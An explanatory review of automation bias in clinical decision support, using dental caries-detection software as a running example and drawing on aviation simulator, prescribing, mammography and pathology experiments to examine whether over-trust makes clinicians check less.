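# Does over-trust in automated systems make clinicians check less? The evidence from medicine and what it means for dentistry

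## Over-trust, vigilance and auditing: what the terms mean

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians who use decision support software, which gives them alerts, findings or recommendations about a patient. This software makes mistakes, and the usual safeguard is for a clinician to review each output and accept, reject or correct it. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, calls this clinician "the final filter", and adds that people do not always review well. The worry is that clinicians check the software's output less as they trust it more.

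A dentist might be looking at a bitewing, an X-ray of the crowns of the upper and lower back teeth used to find decay between teeth. Software has wrongly outlined a shadow on a sound upper molar and left a decayed lower premolar unmarked.

The patient is invented, but software of this kind is on the market. In March 2023 the US regulator, the FDA (2023), cleared a version of Overjet Caries Assist, which outlines suspected decay on bitewings. Its maker, Overjet, warns that it can produce false marks and miss decay. Overjet also trained it to mark nothing where neighbouring teeth overlap heavily, unless the shadow is still distinct, because false marks are likely there. An unmarked surface there is therefore poor evidence that the tooth is healthy. The clearance describes the product as "not intended as a replacement for a complete dentist's review". Innolitics (2025) published a copy of the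 November 2025 clearance for a newer product, DTX Studio Assist, which contains nearly the same sentence.

### The terms, applied to the two teeth

Over-trust means believing that a system is more reliable than it is. A dentist over-trusts the software if they believe it finds practically all decay when it doesn't. Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever the person believes about it. A dentist who doubts the software but is running forty minutes late, and looks only at the marked molar, relies on it without over-trusting it. Lee and See (2004) point out in *Trust in Automation* that reliance also comes in degrees. The dentist may skip the unmarked teeth, glance at them or study them.

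A commission error is acting on a wrong flag or recommendation, as when the dentist drills the sound molar because of the outline. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the dentist leaves the premolar alone because nothing marked it. Both terms require that the software caused the error, so they do not cover a dentist who would have overlooked the decayed premolar anyway. A commission error can also be a decision not to act. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), the commission error was withholding a safe medicine after a false alert.

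Three more terms describe what the dentist is supposed to be doing.

Vigilance is sustained attention to rare events that need a response. Here the rare event is decay on a tooth that the software has missed. Verification means checking one output against independent evidence, such as the unmarked image, a drug reference or the patient. A dentist can verify the software's outline by hiding it and reading the X-ray, or by examining the tooth in the mouth, but not by looking harder at the outline. Auditing means checking a system's performance over many cases. A practice might have two dentists read 300 old bitewings without the software and then compare their readings with the software's marks.

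Neither verification nor auditing can replace the other. A dentist who verifies every image may catch a decayed premolar that the software missed without knowing how often the software misses decay. An audit can measure that rate, but the patient's premolar can still go untreated. The audit also has to include teeth the software didn't mark, although reviewing them is laborious, because reviewing only the marked teeth reveals false marks but not missed decay.

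Verification also requires evidence that the clinician can check the output against. For a bitewing, that evidence is on the screen, but it may not be when an opaque program computes a recommendation from hundreds of items in a patient's record. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that if no clinician could assess the relevant factors in a reasonable time, the product has become "decision substitution", even if the vendor sells it as support.

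The literature uses these terms less consistently than these definitions suggest. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on automation, which is a behaviour. A 2026 paper, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, defines it as a tendency to over-trust, which is a belief. Lyell and colleagues use an older definition that concerns checking, in which automated cues replace "vigilant information seeking and processing". Because the definitions differ, two studies that both report automation bias can have measured different things.

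Automation complacency, a related term, means monitoring a machine less closely than its actual error rate and the stakes warrant. Researchers long treated it separately from automation bias, until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) proposed that attention could explain both. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues dislike the term in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009). They find no general agreement on what complacency is or how to measure it, and they share the concern that the word blames the operator for what may be a fault of the tool. The word "warrant" in the definition partly addresses these objections, because checking a very reliable machine less often can be a sensible use of time. It is complacency only when the errors and their consequences call for more checking. Someone still has to decide how much checking is enough, which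 is hard without knowing the error rate.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity and specificity together describe how often this kind of software is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software labels as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels as healthy. Overjet tested its software, with no dentist involved, on 27,920 tooth surfaces in bitewings, and the FDA summary reports a sensitivity of 76.6% and a specificity of 99.1%. The table applies these figures to 10,000 surfaces, assuming that 1,000 have decay.

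| | Decayed | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks the surface | 766 | 81 | 847 |
| Software leaves it unmarked | 234 | 8,919 | 9,153 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is 766 out of 1,000, and specificity is 8,919 out of 9,000. The decayed premolar is one of the 234 false negatives, and the sound molar is one of the 81 false positives.

The bottom row of outputs shows why vigilance is difficult here. The software misses nearly a quarter of the decay, but only about one in 39 of the surfaces it leaves unmarked has decay. A dentist who assumes that every unmarked surface is healthy will therefore be right about 97% of the time, and a dentist who inspects them all will usually find nothing, so day-to-day experience makes the software look better at finding decay than it is.

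How much a dentist should trust a mark depends on how common decay is. In the table, about nine marks in ten are correct. If only 100 of the 10,000 surfaces had decay, the same software would produce about 77 correct marks and 89 false ones, so more than half of its marks would be wrong. A dentist who moved from a practice where decay is common to one where it is rare, and trusted the marks as much as before, would then be over-trusting them.

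An average also doesn't show how sensitivity differs between kinds of decay. It was 79.9% for new decay and 60.9% for secondary decay, which forms beside an existing filling. Someone who expects the software to catch four in five cases is about right for new decay but over-trusts it for secondary decay. Three dentists judged which teeth were decayed from the images alone, without anyone opening the teeth to check, and an oral radiologist settled their disagreements.

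### The claim as a chain

People who say that over-trust makes clinicians careless are making several claims at once. Laid out in order, with the evidence that each would need, they are:

1. The dentist over-trusts the software. Showing this takes two numbers, namely what the dentist believes the software's reliability to be and what it actually is in that practice. A questionnaire on which the dentist ticks "I trust the system" supplies neither, because high trust in a highly reliable system is not over-trust. An audit can supply the actual figure.
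2. The dentist therefore checks less. Researchers have to record the checking itself: how long the dentist looks at unmarked teeth, where the eyes go, whether a prescriber opens the drug reference. They need the same record from clinicians working without the software. To support the "therefore", they also need to show that belief makes the difference, for instance by describing the same software to one randomly chosen group as excellent and to another as mediocre.
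3. The dentist therefore misses the software's errors. This requires cases where the researchers already know that the output is wrong. They can plant errors, which means inserting wrong outputs on purpose, or have an expert panel establish the truth beforehand. They must then show that the people who checked less were the ones who missed more, and that checking explains it rather than, say, skill.
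4. Patients are therefore harmed. Here somebody has to follow the patients. Filling a sound tooth does harm at once. Overlooked early decay may grow until it reaches the nerve, or it may stay as it is, or the dentist may find it at the next visit in time to treat it.

Evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. A study that plants errors and counts how many participants miss tests the third link, but it doesn't show whether they trusted the system too much or looked too little. Shorter viewing times are evidence for the second link, but participants may still have looked for long enough.

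### Why a fair test has three conditions

When an experiment gives clinicians software that is sometimes wrong, the number of times they go along with its mistakes means almost nothing on its own, because some of them would have made the same mistakes without the software.

Lyell and colleagues used a better design. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients in a simulated prescribing system, and each patient's list contained one medicine that was plainly unsafe for that patient. Every student worked under three conditions:

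- No aid: the system gave no alerts, and the students knew this.
- Correct aid: an alert appeared for the unsafe medicine and for nothing else.
- Wrong aid: no alert appeared for the unsafe medicine, and a false alert appeared for a safe one.

The researchers randomly assigned patients to conditions so that the harder cases were not all in the same condition. They also told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and instructed them to always double-check with the drug reference, which was available throughout.

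Suppose 100 dentists read our bitewing in each condition, and 40 overlook the decayed premolar with no software, 15 when the software marks it, and 60 when the software leaves it unmarked. The wrong output causes 20 extra misses, 60 compared with 40 without software. Someone who compared only the correct and wrong aid would find 45 extra misses and attribute them all to misplaced trust, but 25 of those come from losing the help of a correct mark. If only 40 dentists had overlooked the unmarked premolar, the wrong output would have caused no extra misses, but the two-way comparison would still have shown a gap of 25.

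Software can lead dentists into mistakes and still improve their results on average. On the same numbers, if the software has a sensitivity of 76.6%, dentists using it would overlook the decay in about 26 cases out of 100 (0.766 × 15 + 0.234 × 60), against 40 without it. This assumes that the decay the software leaves unmarked is no harder for a dentist to see than the rest, which may well be false. An experiment without all three conditions will tend to find only the harm or only the benefit.

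### Why a wrong decision does not show that checking fell

Even the three-condition design measures only decisions. It could show convincingly that dentists overlook the premolar more often when the software leaves it unmarked, but not that they searched less. Alberdi and colleagues describe three ways an aid that gives no prompt could lead to a miss, and the person searches less in only one of them.

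They call that route reduced search. The dentist looks at the marked molar and never properly examines the premolar. In what they call explicit diagnostic misuse, the dentist examines the premolar and notices the shadow, but counts the missing mark as evidence that the shadow is harmless, giving the software more weight than its designers intended. Their remaining route is a raised threshold. The dentist sees a faint shadow that would have been enough to act on before the software was introduced, but now wants stronger evidence unless the software has marked it. In an eye-tracking recording, the last two could look like adequate checking.

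Reduced search doesn't require over-trust either. Alberdi and colleagues point out that false prompts take time and effort to work through, and a person busy explaining them away may not finish looking at everything else. A dentist who thinks poorly of the software could miss the premolar for this reason. Lyell and colleagues also describe "looking but not seeing", in which people have all the necessary information in view but still make the error.

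A medication mix-up in PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* shows how checking and error can go together. A hospital patient was due 300 mg of Dilantin, a drug for epilepsy. A member of the pharmacy staff had accepted diltiazem, a heart drug with a similar-looking name, in the computer system. The nurse who fetched the dose noticed that the screen of the dispensing cabinet disagreed with the handwritten entry on the medication record, and believed the screen. By the next morning the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat. The nurse had compared the two sources and seen the conflict. What went wrong was the choice between them, and an instruction to look more carefully would not obviously have helped. (One incident like this proves that the last link of the chain can hold. It gives no idea how often.)

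### The opposite failure

If the software instead marks the premolar correctly and the dentist dismisses the mark, this is under-reliance, which means ignoring a system that is right. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, use "misuse" for over-reliance and "disuse" for the neglect of automation, and Lee and See treat both as forms of inappropriate reliance. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, makes the same point about automated driving, where over-trust endangers people on the road and too little trust leads drivers to keep the wheel when the car would have driven more safely.

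More distrust is therefore a poor aim. In the table above, a dentist who ignored the software entirely would avoid 81 false marks but lose 766 correct ones. The dentist would have found some of that decay unaided, but not all of it.

General distrust is also badly targeted. Alberdi and colleagues borrow a distinction between complying with a warning when it appears and staying passive when none does. A dentist who has seen many false outlines may become sceptical of marks but still treat unmarked teeth as healthy, and would then make fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors. With the Overjet software, whose specificity is much higher than its sensitivity, that scepticism would be misplaced, at least in a practice where decay is common. A dentist who knows that the software does worse beside old fillings and usually marks nothing where teeth overlap has a reason to look hard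 at those places, and can take a clear mark on an otherwise untouched tooth as fairly good evidence of decay.

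## Laboratory studies of people monitoring reliable machines

Aviation investigators used "complacency" to explain incidents before anyone had shown it in an experiment. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence of its effect on performance. Forty people used a desktop flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They kept a drifting target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while the computer monitored the gauges and dealt with most of the faults. They also had to catch the faults it missed.

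For some participants, the computer caught the same share of faults throughout. For the others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the steady computer were catching substantially fewer of the faults it missed than those with the changeable one.

### Steady and changeable machines

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe the procedure in an earlier report on 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the computer caught one, a red light came on and the pointer returned to normal. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press a key. As with the unmarked premolar, the only sign of trouble was in the raw evidence.

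The steady machine caught either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%) of the 16 faults, depending on the participant, and the changeable machine switched between those two levels. The share of the machine's failures that people caught did not differ significantly between the groups in the first ten minutes, but it did in each of the eleven ten-minute blocks that followed. People with the changeable machine were catching more than 80% of its failures after the fourth block, while the steady-machine group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. The steady-machine group improved but still did worse than the other group.

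They had predicted this, reasoning that people form a view of a device early and stop revising it if the device keeps behaving the same way. The level of reliability made no significant difference, which they had not predicted. People whose machine missed seven faults in sixteen monitored it about as badly as people whose machine missed two. But the experiment spread 24 people over several conditions, so it could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the machine was less reliable, though still fewer than when they monitored by hand.

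In the 1993 paper, participants also monitored the gauges as their only task. They then caught failures very efficiently, whether the machine was steady or changeable. This is important to the argument about trust because, whatever participants believed about the automation, they didn't miss much until they had something else to do.

Even the better machine missed two faults every ten minutes, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested a rarer failure. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, the automation failed just once in a half-hour session. Participants had a simple monitoring task, a more complex one, or the complex one alongside other tasks. Among those with the simple task or with several tasks, more people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. People who had only the complex task did equally well early and late.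 Monitoring therefore seems to decline over time when the task is dull or when people have too much to do, and it may hold up when they have a single absorbing task.

### Long watches and rare targets

Monitoring can also get worse when there is no automation to trust. During the Second World War, British radar operators missed more submarines once a watch had lasted about half an hour. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory by having people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double steps. They also detected fewer double steps as time went on. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) distinguishes it from complacency, which arises when people work with highly reliable automation.

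The vigilance decrement can't explain the main 1993 result, because both groups spent the same amount of time at the simulator. It might well explain some misses in a clinic, and telling clinicians to trust their software less would not prevent those.

The rare-target effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when one picture in a hundred did. They gave up sooner when tools were rare, and Wolfe's group later found that people also want stronger evidence before they report a rare target. For a dentist, that would be the raised threshold described earlier, in which a faint shadow no longer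 seems enough to act on.

The table combines this with the sensitivity figures for dental software. It keeps the earlier example of 10,000 surfaces, 1,000 of them decayed, and holds specificity at 99.1% while sensitivity improves. Only the top row uses the sensitivity that Overjet measured.

| Sensitivity | Decayed surfaces left unmarked | All unmarked surfaces | Decay among unmarked surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
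| 76.6% | 234 | 9,153 | 1 in 39 |
| 85% | 150 | 9,069 | 1 in 60 |
| 95% | 50 | 8,969 | 1 in 179 |
| 99% | 10 | 8,929 | 1 in 893 |

As the software improves, a dentist who searches the unmarked surfaces finds something less and less often, and the rare-target effect suggests that the dentist will then miss a larger share of what is there. The patient may still be better off. Suppose a dentist catches 70% of the 234 decayed surfaces in the top row, which leaves about 70 untreated. With a sensitivity of 95%, only 50 would go untreated even if the dentist caught none of them. A smaller improvement is less safe. At 85%, a dentist who had grown less watchful and caught only half of the remaining decay would leave 75 surfaces untreated, slightly more than with the worse software. (The catch rates are invented, and nothing here shows that such a modest improvement would lower them that far.)

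### An explanation from attention

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey try to explain these results without treating complacency as a character flaw. Their account starts with a person who has too many tasks to attend fully to all of them. Performance on the manual tasks drops at once if they are neglected. The automated task seems to run without help, so the person's attention moves away from it, which may be a sensible decision at that stage.

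The automation is right most of the time, and when it is wrong the person may never find out. In the simulator, for example, the computer reset any missed fault after ten seconds without any alert. Each uneventful stretch makes it easier to look a little less often, and Parasuraman and Manzey call the result "learned carelessness". When the person does notice a failure, they trust the automation less and pay more attention for a while.

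When automation fails while a person's attention is elsewhere, they may not have looked at the raw evidence, or may have looked at it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey apply the same explanation to decision aids, where people rely on an alert, or its absence, instead of checking the evidence properly. A person's general attitude to automation, how consistently the machine performs and the workload all affect how far attention drifts.

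This explains why multitasking matters so much. People with only one task have nothing more urgent to attend to. A separate experiment in the 1992 report supports the idea that tasks compete for attention. When the computer took over the tracking, people became more accurate at monitoring the gauges themselves, although the benefit faded with practice.

On experience and instruction the review is discouraging. It finds complacency in experts as well as novices, and reports that simple practice does not remove it. It also concludes that instructions do not prevent automation bias. The simulator participants already knew that the automation was imperfect, because the researchers had told them so and asked them to supervise it. They had also been told to concentrate on the other two tasks, though, so some of the neglect was obedience. (Training that exposes people to deliberate failures is a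 different matter from a warning, and has its own trials.)

This account does not fully explain the results on the manual tasks. If people shift attention from the gauges to the tracking, their tracking ought to improve, but the 1992 report found no significant difference in tracking between the groups. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes a similar puzzle in an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues with 40 undergraduates. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about "complacency potential" were worse at monitoring the automation, as expected, but they were also worse at tracking. Complacency scores also correlated at 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. The complacency questionnaire may be identifying people who are generally inattentive.

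Over-trust also appears less often in incident reports from real flights than one might expect. Gawron summarises an analysis of 143 reports filed between 1986 and 1992, in which failure to monitor was the major problem. The most frequent reason was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate category with fewer cases, although pilots may find it easier to admit that they were busy than that they trusted the wrong instrument.

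### When checking less is the right choice

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, argue that missed failures do not prove complacency. Nobody can watch every gauge at once, so even an ideal monitor will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often an ideal monitor would check and then show that people check less often. The early experiments only counted how many failures people detected.

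This is a good objection, and it is the reason for the word "warrant" in the definition of complacency. Engineering models of monitoring start from a similar idea. As *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) summarises them, how far people process a piece of information depends on its expected value and on what it costs to get. For a single output, a simple version of the rule is to check when

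p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the loss that finding it would avoid, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a dentist is deciding whether to check a tooth surface that the software left unmarked. Let p be the chance that the surface has decay. All the other values here are invented. A proper check costs £0.20 of the dentist's time and finds decay 60% of the time when it is there. Finding it now saves £60 in later treatment and discomfort. With the software that Overjet tested, p is 1 in 39, so a check is worth about £0.92 (1/39 × 0.6 × £60) and the dentist should do it. With a sensitivity of 99%, p is 1 in 893 and a check is worth about £0.04, so the dentist should spend the time on something else. Checking breaks even when p is 1 in 180.

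On these numbers, the ten decayed surfaces that the second dentist leaves untreated would then be an acceptable loss, and it would be a mistake to call the dentist complacent. The dentist should still check the marks, because roughly one in ten is false in the original example. Even with the other values unchanged, checking a marked surface is therefore worth more than £3.

It's much harder to excuse the simulator participants this way. If they had been adjusting their monitoring to the error rate, those whose machine missed seven faults in sixteen should have monitored it more closely, and caught more of its failures, than those whose machine missed two. There was no such difference. However, L was close to zero for everyone, because a missed fault did no damage and corrected itself, so participants had some reason to put little effort into watching the gauges.

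The rule is difficult to apply in a clinic, mainly because nobody gives the dentist the value of p. Day-to-day experience is a poor guide to p, and people can overestimate or underestimate it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites studies in which people underestimated the reliability of imperfect automation, perhaps because they expected it to be perfect and so gave each error too much weight. An average value is not enough either, because the software does worse beside old fillings.

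The value of d depends on how hard the output is to verify. If people also detect fewer targets when targets are rare, d falls along with p, and both declines weaken the case for checking. The dentist bears c during a busy morning, while most of L falls on the patient, perhaps a year later. A dentist who weighs only the consequences for themselves will therefore check too little, even if they know the error rate exactly.

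### The cost of disagreeing

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied the effort needed to reject an AI's answer, which is not quite the same as the effort needed to check it. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to review greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a value attributed to an AI but written by the researchers, and judged whether the value was correct. Half of the workers only had to mark a value as incorrect, while the other half also had to find the right value and type it in.

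Having to supply the right value made workers reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics and time on the task. Because the extra work came only after a worker had decided to reject a value, some workers may have checked properly, seen the error and let it pass. Disagreeing also takes more effort than agreeing for a dentist who has to justify every dismissed mark in writing but can accept one with a click.

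The experiment also tested whether early experience with the AI matters. For half of the workers the first three values were all correct, and for the other half they were all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how they judged the remaining seven, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people form a lasting view of a machine early. Three tables may be too few to form such a view, or people may judge each table separately when they see only one at a time. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference either.

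Workers who had expressed more favourable views of AI in an earlier survey let more errors through and were less accurate. This is consistent with over-trust, but the researchers didn't assign the attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the workers had taken the survey. The survey also measured attitudes to AI in general rather than beliefs about how often this particular system is right.

The kind of error mattered far more than anything the researchers varied. Workers caught 82% of misspelled values, such as those with two digits confused, but only 31% of the errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules. For errors of the second kind, d was low however hard people tried. Four of the seven scored values were wrong, an error rate that no clinic would tolerate. The study also had no group working without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions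 made people perform worse than they would have alone.

### From the simulator to the clinic

These researchers controlled when the machine was wrong and assigned people to conditions at random, so they could show that a steady machine and a competing task cause people to miss failures. Observing clinicians at work can rarely establish cause. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) extends the finding to clinicians and predicts that they will be least likely to catch errors when the system is generally reliable, they are juggling several tasks and their shift is ending. This prediction is based on earlier research, not on new measurements of clinicians.

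Professional training probably does not fully protect against over-trust. Gawron describes an experiment in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing. However, in an earlier experiment in the same series, only 35% of the students used the aid under normal conditions and 50% under heavy workload, so not everyone in these experiments was eager to hand over their work.

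The size of the effect doesn't carry over to dentistry. The simulator participants had practised for ten minutes, whereas a dentist reading a bitewing is using a skill acquired over years. A drifting pointer was visible for only ten seconds, but an X-ray stays on the screen and the dentist can go back to it. Both differences should make dentists better at catching errors than the simulator participants. Delayed feedback may have the opposite effect. A dentist who overlooks the unmarked premolar might learn of it at the next check-up, or never if the patient moves to another practice, and each uneventful week until then gives the dentist a reason to check a little less.

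## Experiments that gave clinicians deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis that includes a longer account of the review by Goddard and colleagues, pooled four healthcare experiments. In each, some participants saw incorrect computer output and others did the same work without it. Those who saw it made a wrong decision on 231 of 427 occasions (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for the others. In the pooled analysis, incorrect output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

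In absolute terms, that is about 12 extra wrong decisions in every hundred. Participants would have made most of the wrong decisions anyway, so attributing all of them to the wrong advice would make its effect look more than four times as large.

The evidence behind the 26% is thin. Goddard started with 13,821 papers, kept 74 and found only these four similar enough to combine. They date from 1995 to 2009, long before current AI. Three tested people reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity, with or without a computer's interpretation. The fourth compared how well nurses spotted errors in computer-generated and handwritten drug orders, so it hardly tested the effect of advice. One of the ECG studies contributed 360 readings by only 30 physicians. A physician who defers to the computer once will probably do so again, so the real uncertainty is likely wider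 than the interval.

Goddard considers "negative consultations" a clearer measure. These are cases in which a clinician has the right answer, sees the computer's output and switches to a wrong one. This happened in 6% to 11% of cases in four other studies. In one of them, a 1999 study of diagnostic software, clinicians gained the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and lost it in 6%. These studies had no comparison group, so some clinicians may have switched because they had second thoughts, not because of the software.

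### Wrong alerts in electronic prescribing

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues used all three conditions described earlier. The 120 medical students made these errors:

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine (omission) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine (commission) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Missing alerts raised omission errors by about 29 percentage points, and false alerts raised commission errors by 57. Commission errors had much more room to rise because students rarely made them without alerts. As a proportion of the decisions students got right without alerts, the two effects were almost the same size. Students caught 50.9% of the dangerous medicines without alerts, and missing alerts reduced those catches by 56%. They prescribed 92.6% of the safe medicines without alerts, and false alerts reduced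 those correct decisions by 61%.

The paper also reports that correct alerts reduced the number of errors students made by 58.8%, from 320 without alerts to 132, and that wrong alerts increased it by 86.6%, to 597. These totals include errors that the experiment did not set up, most of them transcription mistakes, so they are a poor measure of how strongly the alerts influenced the students.

Students had to prescribe eight medicines for some patients and three for others, and in some scenarios a dose calculation interrupted them. Neither the longer lists nor the interruptions made students more likely to follow wrong alerts. This seems to conflict with the simulator studies, in which over-trust depended on a competing task. However, the longer lists hardly changed the rate of missed errors even without alerts, so they may not have made the task much harder. The interruptions were also mild,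 because the half-finished order was still on the screen when students returned to it.

The students were not simply obedient. They overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of scenarios, sometimes because the patient already took the medicine regularly. Many of those who rejected a false alert cited the drug reference. One wrote, "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information". These students had verified the alert, as the instructions asked everyone to do. (The next section covers how often students opened the reference.)

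Most of the students rated their knowledge of medicines as no better than fair, and only seven had any training in electronic prescribing. Experienced prescribers would presumably miss fewer dangerous medicines without alerts, so they would gain less from correct alerts. They might also be less likely to follow wrong ones.

### How often would the alerts have to be wrong?

These figures make it possible to estimate how unreliable the alerts would have to be before students did better without them. Let w be the share of scenarios in which the alerts are wrong. For omissions, the break-even point is where

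8.3 × (1 − w) + 77.8 × w = 49.1

which gives w = 40.8 / 69.5, or about 59%. The alerts could be wrong in more than half of the scenarios and students would still miss fewer dangerous medicines than they would without them. For commissions, the same calculation gives w = 2.1 / 59.0, or about 4%.

The two results differ so much because correct alerts prevented many omissions but very few commissions. Students rarely withheld a safe medicine in the first place, and the fall from 7.4% to 5.3% was not statistically significant. If that fall was due to chance, correct alerts did not reduce commissions, and any false alerts would cause net harm by this measure.

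An overall verdict depends on how bad each error is. If missing a dangerous medicine and withholding a safe one count equally, the break-even point is about 33%. If missing a dangerous medicine counts ten times as much, it is about 54%. A pharmacist who assessed the nine dangerous medicines rated one error as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant, so most people would probably give more weight to the missed dangers.

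None of these percentages applies outside this task, because every patient's list contained a dangerous medicine. Suppose instead that 50 patients in 1,000 have one and that the software flags all 50. If prescribers behaved like the students, they would miss about 25 of these medicines without alerts and about 4 with them, so the software would prevent roughly 20 omissions. But a false alert can appear for any of the 1,000 patients, and each one adds 0.57 of a wrongly withheld medicine on average. Only 36 false alerts would cause 20 commissions, enough to cancel the benefit if the two errors count equally. A false-alert rate of 3.6% would therefore be enough, even though the software never misses a danger. (Prescribers who saw that many false alerts would probably start to override them, and would then override some correct ones too.)

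### Wrong marks on mammograms

Early imaging experiments mostly used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, summarise two influential results from mammography. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found that incorrect CAD output led readers to miss cancers that people can detect unaided. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) found that CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the readers who were worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six who were best.

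The second result suggests that an average across readers can hide a serious drop in some readers' performance. If it holds, a strong reader who adopts CAD would miss 14 or 15 more cancers in every hundred, while a weak one would find one or two more. But six readers is a small group, and those who do best in one round tend to do somewhat worse in the next, with or without software.

Results from other CAD studies are mixed on whether automation bias occurs. In Goddard's review, four studies found that inaccurate CAD output lowered both sensitivity and specificity. Another four found that sensitivity rose with CAD while specificity fell. A few looked for automation bias and found none. In one of these, from 2001, readers fairly easily dismissed the software's false marks, which appeared in places where people don't tend to see anything suspicious. Automation bias may therefore depend largely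 on whether the software's errors look like human ones. For a dentist, an outline around a dark band that resembles decay is much harder to dismiss than one around the edge of a filling.

The largest effects come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram is. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

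| Experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All 50 mammograms came with a suggestion, so these gaps of 37 to 60 points combine the harm of wrong suggestions with the loss of help from correct ones. The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was correct, although one would expect the more experienced readers to do better. Correct suggestions may have raised the inexperienced readers to the level of the others, so much of their 60-point gap may reflect the loss of that help. The differences between the groups in the last column are more informative, because everyone there had the same wrong suggestions. Very experienced readers gave the correct category more than twice as often as inexperienced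 ones, but were still wrong more than half the time. A wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer, since two of the categories lead to the same routine follow-up.

Performance fell least among Dratsch's most experienced readers but most among Povyakalo's best readers. These findings are less contradictory than they look, because years of experience are not the same as skill at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Povyakalo also compared readers with their own unaided performance, which left the best readers the most room to get worse.

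### Real AI errors in pathology

Dratsch's AI product was fictitious, and the older CAD systems have little in common with current software. The newest comparable experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), used a working AI model and left its mistakes as they were. Nearly all of the 28 participants were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with the AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

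The percentage matters because genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells to work reliably. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one common kind of DNA sequencing. On 38 of 560 occasions (7%), an expert who had been right unaided switched to the wrong side when the AI's estimate was wrong. On 29 occasions, an expert who had been wrong unaided switched to the right side when the AI's estimate was correct.

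Yet the AI reduced the mean error of the estimates, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when experts had unlimited time and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds per image. The AI could make estimates more accurate overall while moving some of them to the wrong side of the cutoff.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far experts moved towards the AI, using a version of a measure called the weight of advice:

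weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

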